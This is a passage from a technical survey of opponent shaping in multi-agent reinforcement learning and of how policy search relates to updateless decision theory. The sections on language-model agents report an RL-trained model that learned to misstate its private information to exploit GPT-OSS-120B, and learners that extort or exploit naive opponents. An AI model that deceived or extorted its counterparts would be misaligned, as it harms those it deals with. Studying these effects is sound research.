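The left-hand term is the direct term, and the right-hand term is the response term when the environment is a learner. The response term's first bracket measures how the agent's policy changes the opponent's update, and its second measures how much the agent gains from that change. LOLA ignores the dependence of ∇₂V₁ on θ₁, which simplifies the calculation.

Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, prove a general version, with a "direct term" and a "shaping term", for any opponent whose internal state changes by a differentiable rule. That state is the opponent's parameters in LOLA and the opponent's belief about the agent's hidden role in their own method, which is closer to how drivers form expectations about a car. They report better results than PPO in games where players conceal their roles.

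In the leader-follower game, a naive follower raises r by η(2p − 1) at each update. The leader's return after one update is 2 − p + 2r + 2η(2p − 1), which has slope −1 + 4η in p, so the leader moves towards the lower row only if η is above ¼. At η = 0.1 the slope is −0.6 and the leader ends up on the upper row, because one update includes too little of the follower's response. If the leader looked three updates ahead, the slope would be +0.2.

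To encourage cooperation, shaping also needs a way for the agent to reward it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier for two copies, a naive learner gains more from defecting the more the shaper cooperates. The response term is then negative, so the shaper learns to defect even faster than an ordinary learner would. Against a copy, which cooperates as often as the agent does, the response term is positive. In repeated play, an agent can reward cooperation by making its next move depend on the opponent's last one.

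### Tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and colleagues used the iterated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 and −3 when only one player defects. With these payoffs, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If the agent cooperates with probability x after the opponent cooperates and y after it defects, then each time the opponent cooperates it loses 1 immediately and gains an expected 2γ(x − y) from the next round, where γ is the discount factor. At their discount factor of 0.96, the opponent benefits from cooperating once x − y exceeds 0.52. An ordinary learner has no reason to widen this difference, but a shaper does, because a wider difference moves the opponent's next update towards cooperation.

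Each agent had five parameters, which set its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners earned an average of −1.98 per round, close to the payoff for constant mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA agents earned −1.06 and played tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, 81% of the time, while naive pairs did so 20.8% of the time. These runs used exact derivatives, but LOLA pairs still earned −1.17 when the agents estimated derivatives from sampled games. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the researchers were surprised that tit-for-tat emerged.

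"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" also tests its method, LOLA, in the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a small grid. An agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Naive learners picked up every coin they could, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour.

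LOLA requires the opponent's parameters, rewards and learning rule, which opponents rarely share. Foerster and colleagues therefore had the agent estimate the opponent's policy from its observed moves. This works less well, and in the Coin Game the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60%. The agent must also still assume a learning rate for the opponent, which *COLA* (2022) points out may differ from the real one. In the leader-follower game, a wrong guess about whether η is above or below ¼ reverses the direction of the leader's update.

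### The opponent's learning run as one episode

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) avoids modelling the opponent's learning rule. Its method, M-FOS, treats each whole game as one step of a *meta-game*. The state is the pair of policies the players have just used, the action is the agent's next policy, and the reward is the agent's return in the next game. Between steps, the opponent updates by whatever learning rule it has. After 100 steps, the opponent starts again from a new random policy, and a standard algorithm such as PPO adjusts the rule by which M-FOS chooses policies.

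If the opponent is a naive learner, including its policy in the state makes the environment an ordinary Markov decision process, because the opponent's next policy depends only on the current state and the agent's action. No response term is missing at this level. Ordinary reinforcement learning then finds the effects of shaping by trial and error over a long horizon, without second derivatives. However, the agent must watch the opponent learn from scratch many times, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

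Against naive learners, M-FOS learned *extortion*, which William Press and Freeman Dyson first described in 2012. An extorting policy enforces a fixed linear relation between the two players' payoffs. For example, the extorter can ensure that it gains three times as much over mutual defection as its opponent does. With LOLA's payoffs and no discounting, an opponent that always cooperates then earns −1.57 and the extorter earns −0.71. The opponent's best reply is to cooperate, since mutual defection would give it −2. M-FOS also learned to exploit LOLA agents.

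The simplest form of M-FOS still takes the opponent's policy as input. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) presents SHAPER, which uses a single recurrent network whose memory carries over from one game to the next, so it can use the history of play to track the opponent's learning.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) learn the update rule itself in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. A network reads the agent's own payoffs and the moves of the last match, then outputs a change to the policy. They trained it over lifetimes of 100 matches. In 40% of them it played against a copy, in 40% against naive learners, and in the rest against opponents that nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected. In tests over 50 matches of 20 rounds, a naive learner ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while the trained agent cooperated in 16.4%.

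They then replayed each lifetime with the agent using its final policy throughout. The naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The agent's gains therefore came from changing its policy as the opponent learned, whereas a Stackelberg leader commits to one policy.

Their rule ranked first on average against established methods across five games, with a normalised score of 0.815 compared with 0.713 for SHAPER. In the prisoner's dilemma it earned the most, although it earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings. In the Coin Game, the learned rule amounted to REINFORCE with no shaping. The researchers attribute this to the rule's restricted form, which could only rescale the ordinary update in that game.

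### Language models as shapers

The same contrast between ordinary learning and shaping appears when the players are language models. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, used two copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2b. Each copy chose a move by generating a single token. A trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive copy updated with PPO after each episode. The shaper updated only at the end of the trial, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes.

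Two naive copies ended up defecting against each other in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and earned 1.00 each. A shaper earned 3.96, while its opponent earned 0.10. Giving one agent the outcome counts without the longer training horizon did not produce this effect. The opponent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting, so it had failed to learn its best reply, unlike an extorted player, which accepts a harsh bargain. A better learner might not make the same mistake.

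Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, started from models that often cooperate before training and found that ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning made them greedy in every game they tried. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with *Advantage Alignment*. This method replaces the agent's advantage A₁ at time t with

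A₁(t) + βγA₂(t) Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), summed over earlier times k < t,

where A₂ is the opponent's advantage and β sets the strength of the shaping. If recent play has gone well for the agent, the sum is positive, and the update favours actions that help the opponent. If it has gone badly, the update favours actions that hurt the opponent. The result resembles tit-for-tat, and the method needs no second derivatives. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for more than two agents.

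In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the trained models earned 2.96 per round with the extra term and 1.0 without it. In a harder game, Trust-and-Split, two players exchange messages and then divide coins that are worth ten times more to one of them. Which player values the coins more depends on the players' private hands.

| Pairing in Trust-and-Split | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
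|---|---|---|
| Own reward vs own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward vs summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward vs own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment vs itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment vs own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment vs summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the summed reward do best when paired with each other, but they do worst against a greedy agent they did not train with. Advantage Alignment agents give up some of the joint gain but lose little to greedy opponents. They also take somewhat more than their share from agents that always cooperate.

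Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to exploit fixed opponents. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to misstate whose hand was stronger, and its reward rose as the larger model's fell. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the best strategy it found was to cooperate. However, two of eight Advantage Alignment training runs still ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a different model family broke down. The method also needs the other agents' advantages during training, though the finished policy does not.

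### Two shapers facing each other

A LOLA agent assumes its opponent is a naive learner, which is false when the opponent also uses LOLA. *COLA* calls such agents "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other without adapting in turn. It also reports that LOLA can move away from stable outcomes the players have already reached. Assuming a LOLA opponent instead repeats the mistake one level up, because that opponent would then have to assume a more sophisticated agent, and so on without end.

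Foerster and colleagues tested whether an agent benefits from going one level beyond LOLA and assuming that its opponent uses LOLA. A LOLA agent scored −1.28 against a naive learner, which scored −1.54, and two LOLA agents scored −1.04 each. A second-order agent that correctly assumed a LOLA opponent scored −1.17, worse than the −1.04 it would have scored by using LOLA, so it had no incentive to go a level higher. This result covers only gradient-based rules, and M-FOS later exploited LOLA by searching more widely. Other researchers repaired LOLA's update. According to *LOQA* (2024), one variant interpolates between LOLA and a more stable rule with convergence guarantees, and COLA looks for a pair of updates that are consistent with each other.

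M-FOS avoids the regress because each agent learns from the returns it gets, whatever the other is doing. However, the other agent's meta-policy now changes too, so the meta-game is no longer a fixed environment. Lu and colleagues found plain self-play unstable, so they had each agent begin by playing only naive learners and gradually switch to playing another shaper. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), training against naive learners commonly produces exploitation, while this self-play produces reciprocity.

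Naive learners seem to be essential for cooperation to emerge. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) found that extortion moves agents out of mutual defection, and that two extorters then push each other towards cooperation. A group of only shapers, with no naive learners, stayed in mutual defection.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained the same progression without designating any agent as a shaper. Their agents were sequence models that read the whole history of a 100-round game. They played half of their games against another learning agent and half against a random fixed strategy, without being told which. To do well, they had to infer the opponent's strategy during the game and adapt to it. This made each agent a naive learner within a game, and its opponent could learn to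 extort it over many games. The agents ended up cooperating, but they ended up defecting when the researchers told them who they were playing or removed the fixed strategies.

Lee and colleagues' learned rule also cooperated with its copies, in 93.4% of rounds. This is weaker evidence that self-interest is enough for cooperation, because during training they credited each copy with the average of both players' returns. In Chicken, two players who both drive straight crash and earn nothing. SHAPER and M-FOS agents, which had learned to dominate naive learners, drove straight when they played against the rule. The rule did not yield either, so the players mostly crashed and the SHAPER and M-FOS agents did badly.

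### Shaping as exploitation

A naive learner can end up worse off than if it had never learned. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, assuming the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player that cooperates in 92.9% of rounds against one that cooperates in 16.4% earns about 0.6 a round. Always defecting would guarantee it at least 1 a round. The player followed its gradient at every step, but the other agent kept changing the policy that gradient depended on. Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that deployed agents that train on their interactions could be exploited this way, even by opponents with no access to them.

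They reply that the same technique can benefit both sides. In the Stag Hunt, where two players do best by hunting a stag together but can each catch a hare alone, naive pairs earned 1.30 each and a pair with one shaper earned 3.96 each. In a prisoner's dilemma where they changed the shaper's payoffs so that it gained most from mutual cooperation, the naive opponent's earnings rose from 1.00 to 2.86. But the outcome depended on the shaper's reward. When they instead gave it the sum of both payoffs, the equilibrium became one in which the shaper cooperated and its opponent defected.

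Another approach is to make learners harder to exploit. Lee and colleagues repeatedly trained opponents to beat their current rule, then added those opponents to the rule's training. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, this cut the rule's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144. The method defends against the kinds of opponent its designers thought to train.

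## When policy search makes the choice an updateless agent would make

Search that compares deployed policies learns to one-box in Newcomb's problem, as an updateless agent would. This doesn't show that the search generally makes updateless choices, because an evidential agent can also one-box. Counterfactual mugging is a better test, since an updateless agent pays while causal and evidential agents normally refuse.

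### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes Omega, an honest being that predicts people's decisions. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. You hear about the deal only after the coin has landed tails, and Omega will never come back. Paying now costs $100 and brings nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing had an expected value of zero.

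Nesov points out that anyone who knew of the deal in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if they refused to pay. In the problem there is no time to do that, so the question is whether to pay without a contract.

Whether causal and evidential agents agree to pay depends on when Omega asks. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an evidential agent agrees if Omega asks it to commit before revealing the coin, and refuses afterwards. A causal agent agrees if asked before Omega copies it to make the prediction, because its commitment will affect the copy. Once the copy exists, the agent refuses, even if it hasn't seen the coin yet.

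### Choosing from the prior

Updateless decision theory removes this conflict by having the agent choose once, using the beliefs it held at the start. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) describes an agent as a program S that takes an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and returns an output. Each world is another program, which may call S or predict its output. When S considers an output, it works out how all the worlds it cares about would run if it returned that output.

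Dai writes the mugging as a short program. (Dai swaps heads and tails, but the calculations here use Nesov's version.) If the coin is tails, the program calls S and subtracts 100 if S answers "give $100". If the coin is heads, it predicts what S would answer on tails and adds 10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". S maximises the average over both runs. After seeing tails, S does not set the probability of the heads run to zero, because its answer still affects what happens in that run.

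Dai later changed the theory because the first version could fail to coordinate with itself. For example, suppose someone shows the agent a coin and offers it $10 or $20, but pays nothing unless it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. If the first version expects to choose $10 in the other case, it chooses $10 in this one. The revised version, UDT1.1, compares complete mappings from inputs to outputs, and "always take $20" is the best of them. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule formally. For each mapping f, the agent computes

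EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where the sum is over the ways E in which the possible worlds might run, U(E) is the utility of each, and M(f, E) is the probability that the worlds run that way if the agent implements f. The agent finds the best mapping, f*, before using any input, and then answers each input X with f*(X). As long as it remembers f*, it needs no further calculation.

An updateless agent still uses what it observes. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one at a time, and before each draw the agent states the probability of red. Its score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The best mapping is to state the share of red balls among those that remain, as Bayes' rule gives. This mapping scores −7.98 in total whatever the order of the balls, while always saying ½ scores −10. Updating is best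 here because each prediction affects only its own score, whereas in the mugging the answer on tails also affects the income on heads.

The rule requires the agent to choose its policy at some point, and for some coins it is hard to say when that should be. Omega could replace the coin with a digit of π that nobody has computed, and call it heads if the digit is even. An agent that thinks for long enough before choosing a policy will know the digit. The forum post *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) proposes an agent that uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and picks a policy from those early beliefs. The policy then determines how the agent uses the results of a much longer run. Such an agent learns to pay whenever the digit is too hard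 to compute in the brief first run.

A shorter first run covers more digits, but it means choosing a policy from cruder beliefs. The post calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no principle for setting the length. Martín Soto argues in a comment that no general solution exists, since knowing too little to choose sensibly and knowing too much to stay updateless are two ends of one scale.

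### Matching the theory with training

Each part of the theory has a counterpart in whole-policy search:

| Updateless decision theory | Whole-policy search |
|---|---|
| Prior over possible worlds | Distribution of training episodes |
| Mapping from inputs to outputs | Parameters θ, which set the probability of each action in each state |
| Expected utility of the mapping under the prior | Average return of the deployed policy over all episodes |
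| Reasoning about how a predictor responds to the mapping | Deploying the policy and measuring what happens |
| Following the mapping after an observation | Keeping θ fixed during an episode |

A learner has an advantage in the fourth row. Dai assumes the agent has a "mathematical intuition" for working out the consequences of its answers and lists this as an open problem. A learner needs only enough episodes in which Omega has responded to the policy the learner is running, and doesn't need to understand how Omega predicts it.

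Let p be the probability that the policy pays on tails. Suppose Omega reads the policy and pays out the $10,000 on heads with probability p. If the agent pays with probability q while Omega responds to p, the average return is

V(q, p) = ½ × (−100q) + ½ × 10,000p = 5,000p − 50q.

The direct term is −50 and the response term is +5,000, so the performative value rises with p at a rate of 4,950, and the best policy is p = 1.

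An ordinary learner converges to p = 0. The action value of paying is −100 and that of refusing is 0, so a value learner refuses. For a softmax policy, REINFORCE's average update is −50p(1 − p), which always lowers p. Heads episodes contribute nothing to this update because the agent makes no choice in them, so there is no score to multiply by the $10,000. As the learner stops paying, its average income on heads falls from $5,000 at p = 0.5 to nothing, but neither method attributes this loss to any action.

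Policy search finds the right direction when it measures how the environment responds to each policy. The policies p = 0.6 and p = 0.4 earn averages of $2,970 and $1,980 per episode, which gives a slope of 4,950. The returns are noisy because only a minority of episodes pay the $10,000, but after about 600 episodes of each policy the difference is four times its standard error.

An ordinary learner can also learn to pay if its data include the run Omega uses to predict its choice. Suppose that on heads, Omega runs the policy once, shows it tails, and gives the learner $10,000 if the policy pays in that run. If the learner records this run as one of its own decisions, heads episodes contain a decision followed by a reward. REINFORCE's average update becomes (5,000 − 50)p(1 − p), so the learner learns to pay. A similar argument on LessWrong is that causal and evidential agents can reach the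 updateless choice if they allow for the possibility that they are the copy in Omega's simulation.

Nesov's contract also has a counterpart in training, a $1,000 penalty for refusing. Refusing is then worth −1,000 and paying −100, so any ordinary method learns to pay. But whoever adds the penalty must already know that paying is the better policy.

### The mix of training episodes

The 0.5 in Nesov's calculation is the probability the agent assigned to heads before the toss. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* raises the question of where this probability comes from. A person gets it from Omega's statement that the coin is fair. A learner need not know anything about the coin. Its 0.5 is the share of training episodes in which the coin lands heads, and a different share can lead it to learn a different policy.

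If heads has probability h, the performative value is p × [10,000h − 100(1 − h)]. For p > 0, this is positive only if h exceeds 1/101, or about 1%.

| Share of heads episodes, h | Direct term | Response term | Total | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 | Refuse |
| 0.005 | −99.5 | +50 | −49.5 | Refuse |
| 1/101 | −99 | +99 | 0 | Either |
| 0.1 | −90 | +1,000 | +910 | Pay |
| 0.5 | −50 | +5,000 | +4,950 | Pay |

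An engineer could easily end up in the top row by accident. Heads episodes contain no decisions, so the engineer might reasonably drop them to save computing time. Whole-policy search on the remaining episodes then learns to refuse, although it compares deployed policies correctly. The same thing happens if the engineer keeps all the episodes but judges each policy by its average return after tails, which is −100p. Both choices leave the heads episodes out of the evaluation, much as a Bayesian agent discards the heads world after seeing tails.

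Episodes in which Omega never appears can also affect which policy is better. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, which asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. If a share m of episodes involve No-mega and the rest are ordinary muggings with a fair coin, paying is better when 4,950(1 − m) exceeds 10,000m, or when m is below about 33%. (Another commenter got 9/29, or 31%, by a calculation that in effect sets the payment at $1,000.) Some commenters objected that a person facing Omega can ignore No-mega, because the problem says Omega is the one who appeared. Others replied that an updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega on those grounds, since its policy also affects the worlds where No-mega appears. For a learner, whether paying is better depends on the share of each kind of episode in its training.

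### Why paying goes further than one-boxing

The Newcomb bandit has a single state, so the reward that depends on p arrives in the state where the agent chooses. An agent that takes one box can expect to find it full, so evidential reasoning is enough to recommend taking one box. In the mugging, the agent chooses on tails but the reward that depends on its choice arrives on heads, so after tails, paying is not evidence that the agent will receive any money.

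Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* makes the same distinction. Updateless theories are meant for problems where the payoff depends on what the agent would do given any input, and theories that update first are for the narrower class where the payoff depends only on what the agent does given the input it receives.

The starting state therefore matters, as it did for the car that yields at every junction. The performative value is 10,000p for an agent that always starts on heads and −100p for one that always starts on tails. Under a fair coin, p = 1 is the best policy, but it isn't strongly ratifiable because refusing has the higher action value on tails.

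A policy can also change how often a state occurs. LessWrong's example is Alice, who threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Revenge is costly, and once Bob has stolen it gains her nothing, so standard game theory rules out the threat as irrational. An updateless agent carries it out if this makes theft rare enough. Say that a theft costs Alice 3, revenge costs her another 5, and Bob steals with probability 1 − 0.9r, where r is the probability that she takes revenge. Her performative value is

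−(1 − 0.9r)(3 + 5r),

which is −3 if she never takes revenge and −0.8 if she always does. The direct term is negative at every r, so an ordinary learner in her position gives up on revenge. The full slope is 9r − 2.3, so a learner that follows it also gives up if it starts below about 0.26. Comparing r = 0 with r = 1 directly finds the better policy.

### Causal, evidential or updateless?

People disagree about which decision theory describes reinforcement learning. In online discussions, some argue that any reinforcement learner will one-box in a repeated Newcomb's problem because one-boxing earns more money. One reason given there for calling such learners causal is that they treat their actions as having effects but no causes. Others hold that learners without a model of the world follow evidential decision theory in most or all situations.

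Oesterheld left the question open in 2019. He cited as preliminary work the simulations of an underwater robot that learns whether to repair an oil well, and his own 2018 manuscript, *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*. He tentatively added a 2001 discussion paper by Albert and Heiner that applies an "indirect-evolution approach" to Newcomb's problem. In models of indirect evolution, people act on their preferences, and the preferences that bring material success spread. Selection then works on whole dispositions, as it does in a population of policies. If the predictor fills each person's box according to that person's disposition, the one-boxers get richer.

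Newcomb's problem and the mugging don't fully separate the three theories, but XOR blackmail, which abramdemski's post also covers, helps. In this problem, a house has a 1% chance of a hidden defect that would cost its owner $1,000,000. A predictor who knows whether the house has the defect sends a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: the house has the defect, or the owner will pay on receiving the letter. An evidential agent that gets the letter pays, because paying is a sign that the house is sound. An updateless agent refuses, because paying has no effect on the defect. A policy of always paying leaves the chance of a defect at 1% and costs another $990 on average.

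An ordinary learner ends up paying if the predictor foresees the action the learner will sample. When a letter arrives, the house is sound if the learner pays and defective if it refuses, so it learns a value of −1,000 for paying and −1,000,000 for refusing. REINFORCE estimates that the expected payoff has a slope of +9,010 in the probability of paying, but the true slope is −990. The estimate is wrong because the learner records only the choices it makes after receiving a letter, which leaves out owners of defective houses who would have paid, got no letter and lost $1,000,000 anyway. If the predictor instead reads the learner's probability of paying and treats the owner as someone who will pay with that probability, the learner's sampled action is unrelated to the defect. Paying then only costs $1,000, so the learner refuses.

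| | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual mugging | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal agent | Two boxes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Evidential agent | One box | Refuses | Pays |
| Updateless agent | One box | Pays | Refuses |
| Ordinary learner, predictor foresees the draw | One box | Refuses | Pays |
| Ordinary learner, predictor reads the probabilities | Two boxes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Search that measures the response | One box | Pays | Refuses |

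In these three problems, the same ordinary learning algorithm chooses as the evidential agent does against one kind of predictor and as the causal agent does against the other, so much of the disagreement seems to come from people imagining different predictors. Only the search that measures the response matches the updateless agent. The table assumes accurate predictors, a fair coin in the mugging, and no record of the predictor's runs.

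Repetition adds to the confusion because it can give even a causal agent a reason to pay. Suppose Omega plays the mugging many times with the same agent and predicts that it will do whatever it did on the last tails. Each payment then earns the agent $10,000 on every heads until the next tails, and there is on average one such heads. With a discount factor of 0.9, paying $100 brings in an expected discounted income of about $8,200, so a value learner whose state includes its last answer learns to pay. This is an ordinary Markov decision process in which paying causes the later income. According to LessWrong's entry on the mugging, Eliezer Yudkowsky has similarly argued that most people would pay if Omega were a regular part of the world and often made such offers.

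Whether a learner makes the updateless choice also depends on who computes the reward. Oesterheld shows that the overseer's decision theory determines the choice when the overseer scores only the action, and that the agent's own theory determines it when the overseer sees how much money the agent has made. He considers only causal and evidential overseers. An overseer who reasoned from the prior would give paying on tails a score of 4,950, and an ordinary learner would then learn to pay.

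*The Credit Assignment Problem* describes an older version of the divide between judging actions and judging policies. In the 1970s, John Holland began work on *classifier systems*, programs made of many small rules that compete to control behaviour. In the "Michigan" style, each rule earned or lost credit individually, while in the "Pittsburgh" style, a whole set of rules was kept or discarded according to its total performance. In a Michigan system, a rule for paying Omega on tails loses 100 each time it is used. A Pittsburgh system could keep the rule, because sets that contain it earn 4,950 more per episode on average.

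The same essay notes that policy-gradient methods assume future actions are never responsible for past rewards. A closely related assumption, that an action can affect rewards only by being taken, causes the trouble in Newcomb's problem and the mugging. The essay also conjectures, with low confidence, that any gradient a learner can construct will favour some form of short-sightedness.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

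Aryal and colleagues built agents that choose among policies by calculating each policy's value. Their design comes from *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true world. The agent averages over uncertainty that it can assign probabilities to, and assumes the worst when it has no basis for assigning them, which is called *Knightian uncertainty*. It stores a set of evaluators, each of which scores a policy by its expected return plus a constant called the offset. The policy's value is the lowest of these scores.

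The agent passes both its chosen policy and the action it draws to the environment, so the simulated predictor has access to the true probabilities. The researchers report that the agent chose the better policy in Newcomb's problem at every predictor accuracy and found the best policy in a coordination game.

The worst-case rule probably played no part in the Newcomb result. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so each policy had only one possible environment, and the worst case was the same as the average. Any agent that compared policies by their expected return would have chosen the same way. Aryal and colleagues say that their agent one-boxes "for the correct reason", unlike an evidential agent. Newcomb's problem can't distinguish the two, but the mugging or XOR blackmail could.

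Their rule for learning from observations does bear on the mugging. A Bayesian agent drops the branches that an observation rules out. The infra-Bayesian rule adds the expected return of those branches to the offset, so that the agent's later choices agree with its original plan. After tails, paying is worth ½ × (−100) plus an offset of ½ × 10,000, which is 4,950, and refusing is worth 0. The agent then rescales the evaluators so that a return of zero is worth zero. If it did this separately for each policy, it would subtract the 5,000 again, leaving −100 for paying, and it would refuse. To keep its plan, it would have to apply the same rescaling to all policies. Their Newcomb test doesn't settle this, because that agent doesn't update on anything.

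Another experiment tested what happens when an agent's prior doesn't match the world. One of two levers gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in risky worlds the better lever also occasionally loses the agent 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent whose prior put the share at 1% finished a median of 609.6 behind the best possible policy. The infra-Bayesian agent, which did not assume any particular share of risky worlds, finished 9.6 behind, the same as a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent finished 39.6 behind, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

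## Where policy search and updateless choice come apart

Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail are easy for a policy search that measures the environment's response. In all three, a policy's value is linear in the probability that the learner adjusts, so following the slope leads to the best policy from any starting point. The predictor also examines whichever policy is running, so it responds to each new policy. When either condition fails, the search can settle on a different policy from the one an updateless agent would choose.

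### Slopes that lead to the worse policy

In the coordination game that Bell and colleagues use, an agent that meets its copy and chooses a with probability p earns 2p² + (1 − p)² on average. This is 1 at p = 0, 2/3 at p = 1/3 and 2 at p = 1. These are the game's three ratifiable policies, and they include both the best policy (p = 1) and the worst (p = 1/3). Policy search that follows the full slope, 6p − 2, still leads to b from any p below 1/3. An updateless agent compares all the policies and chooses a.

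Testing policies that are further apart doesn't always help. Because the value is quadratic, two policies at equal distances on either side of p give the slope at p, however far apart they are. For example, an agent at p = 0.3 that tests p = 0 and p = 0.6 measures values of 1 and 0.88, so it moves towards b. An agent that has reached b finds an improvement only if it tests a policy with p above 2/3. Restarting the search works better. If every starting point between 0 and 1 is equally likely, one run in three ends at b, but five separate runs all end there only 0.4% of the time.

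Dai's first version of updateless decision theory had the same weakness, as a coin example showed. In that example, the agent takes $10 or $20 but gets nothing unless it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. Let x and y be the probabilities of taking $20 on heads and on tails. The expected payment is 20xy + 10(1 − x)(1 − y), so an agent that always takes $10 loses money by raising x alone or y alone. A learner that follows the slope from any point where x and y are both below 1/3 ends up taking $10. An agent using the revised theory compares complete mappings from coin results to choices, so it takes $20.

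The difference in expected utility between policy search and updateless choice can be small. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* describes a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of her earlier decision, and Dorothea benefits only if Theodora cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate each time with probability F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. With the payoffs in the paper, Dorothea's expected utility is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². It is 2.08 if she always defects, falls to 1.68 at about p = 0.36 and peaks at 2.19 at about p = 0.88. A learner that starts below 0.36 ends up always defecting, which gives 0.11 less than the maximum.

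People who liken policy search to updateless choice can reply that the two share an objective, and that updateless decision theory doesn't specify how to find the best policy. Finding that policy is hard for any agent. According to Tewolde and colleagues, solving a decision problem with imperfect recall is equivalent to maximising a polynomial over a set of probabilities. It is NP-complete to decide whether some policy reaches a target value or every policy falls short of it by a fixed margin. An updateless agent with limited computing power might therefore have to search locally too.

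Tewolde and colleagues' 2023 paper also considers an agent that imagines changing its probabilities at all of its identical-looking decisions together. This agent would leave b in the coordination game, but the paper proves that finding a policy it would keep is NP-hard in general. The reply is a fair defence of the objective, but it doesn't help predict which policy a given training run will reach, because that depends on where the run starts.

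### Predictors with a threshold

Suppose Newcomb's predictor fills the box only if p exceeds ½. An agent then earns 5 − 5p at or below ½ and 15 − 5p above it. The slope is −5 everywhere except at ½, where it is undefined. An agent that starts at p = 0.9 and follows the exact slope lowers p, and its income rises from 10.5 to nearly 12.5 as it approaches the threshold. When it crosses the threshold, it loses 10, then continues down to p = 0, where it earns 5.

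Comparing two policies reveals the jump in payoff only if they lie on opposite sides of it. abramdemski considers a predictor with a cutoff of 95%. If a search starts at a one-boxing probability of p = 0.5 and compares policies 0.1 above and below its current one, it never tests a policy near the cutoff and ends up two-boxing. An updateless agent that knows the rule can one-box just over 95% of the time, which earns nearly 10.25, slightly more than always one-boxing.

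Even the updateless agent has no best policy in the version with a threshold of ½. It earns 12.45 at p = 0.51 and 12.495 at p = 0.501, and it can always do slightly better by moving closer to ½. Bell and colleagues show that a best policy always exists when the environment responds continuously, and note that one may not exist otherwise. When there is no best policy, both the updateless agent and the search have to choose one that is good enough.

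If the predictor also fills the box at exactly ½, p = ½ is the best policy and earns 12.5, but a causal agent might still be unable to justify it. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* examines causal agents that suspect they may be part of the predictor's model and so have some influence over the box. When the response is smooth, the right beliefs of this kind always make the best policy acceptable. They do the same for every other policy where the slope allows no improvement, such as Dorothea's policy of always defecting.

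The paper proves that when the response jumps, there is a problem in which no reasonable beliefs of this kind support the best policy. With the threshold predictor, for example, an agent that takes one box half the time must be indifferent between its two options. If some degree of suspicion makes it indifferent when the transparent box holds 5, the agent would prefer to take both boxes with the same suspicion if the box held 6, although p = ½ would still be the best policy. The degree of suspicion can't differ between the two cases, because the paper assumes that beliefs about where one is don't depend on the payoffs.

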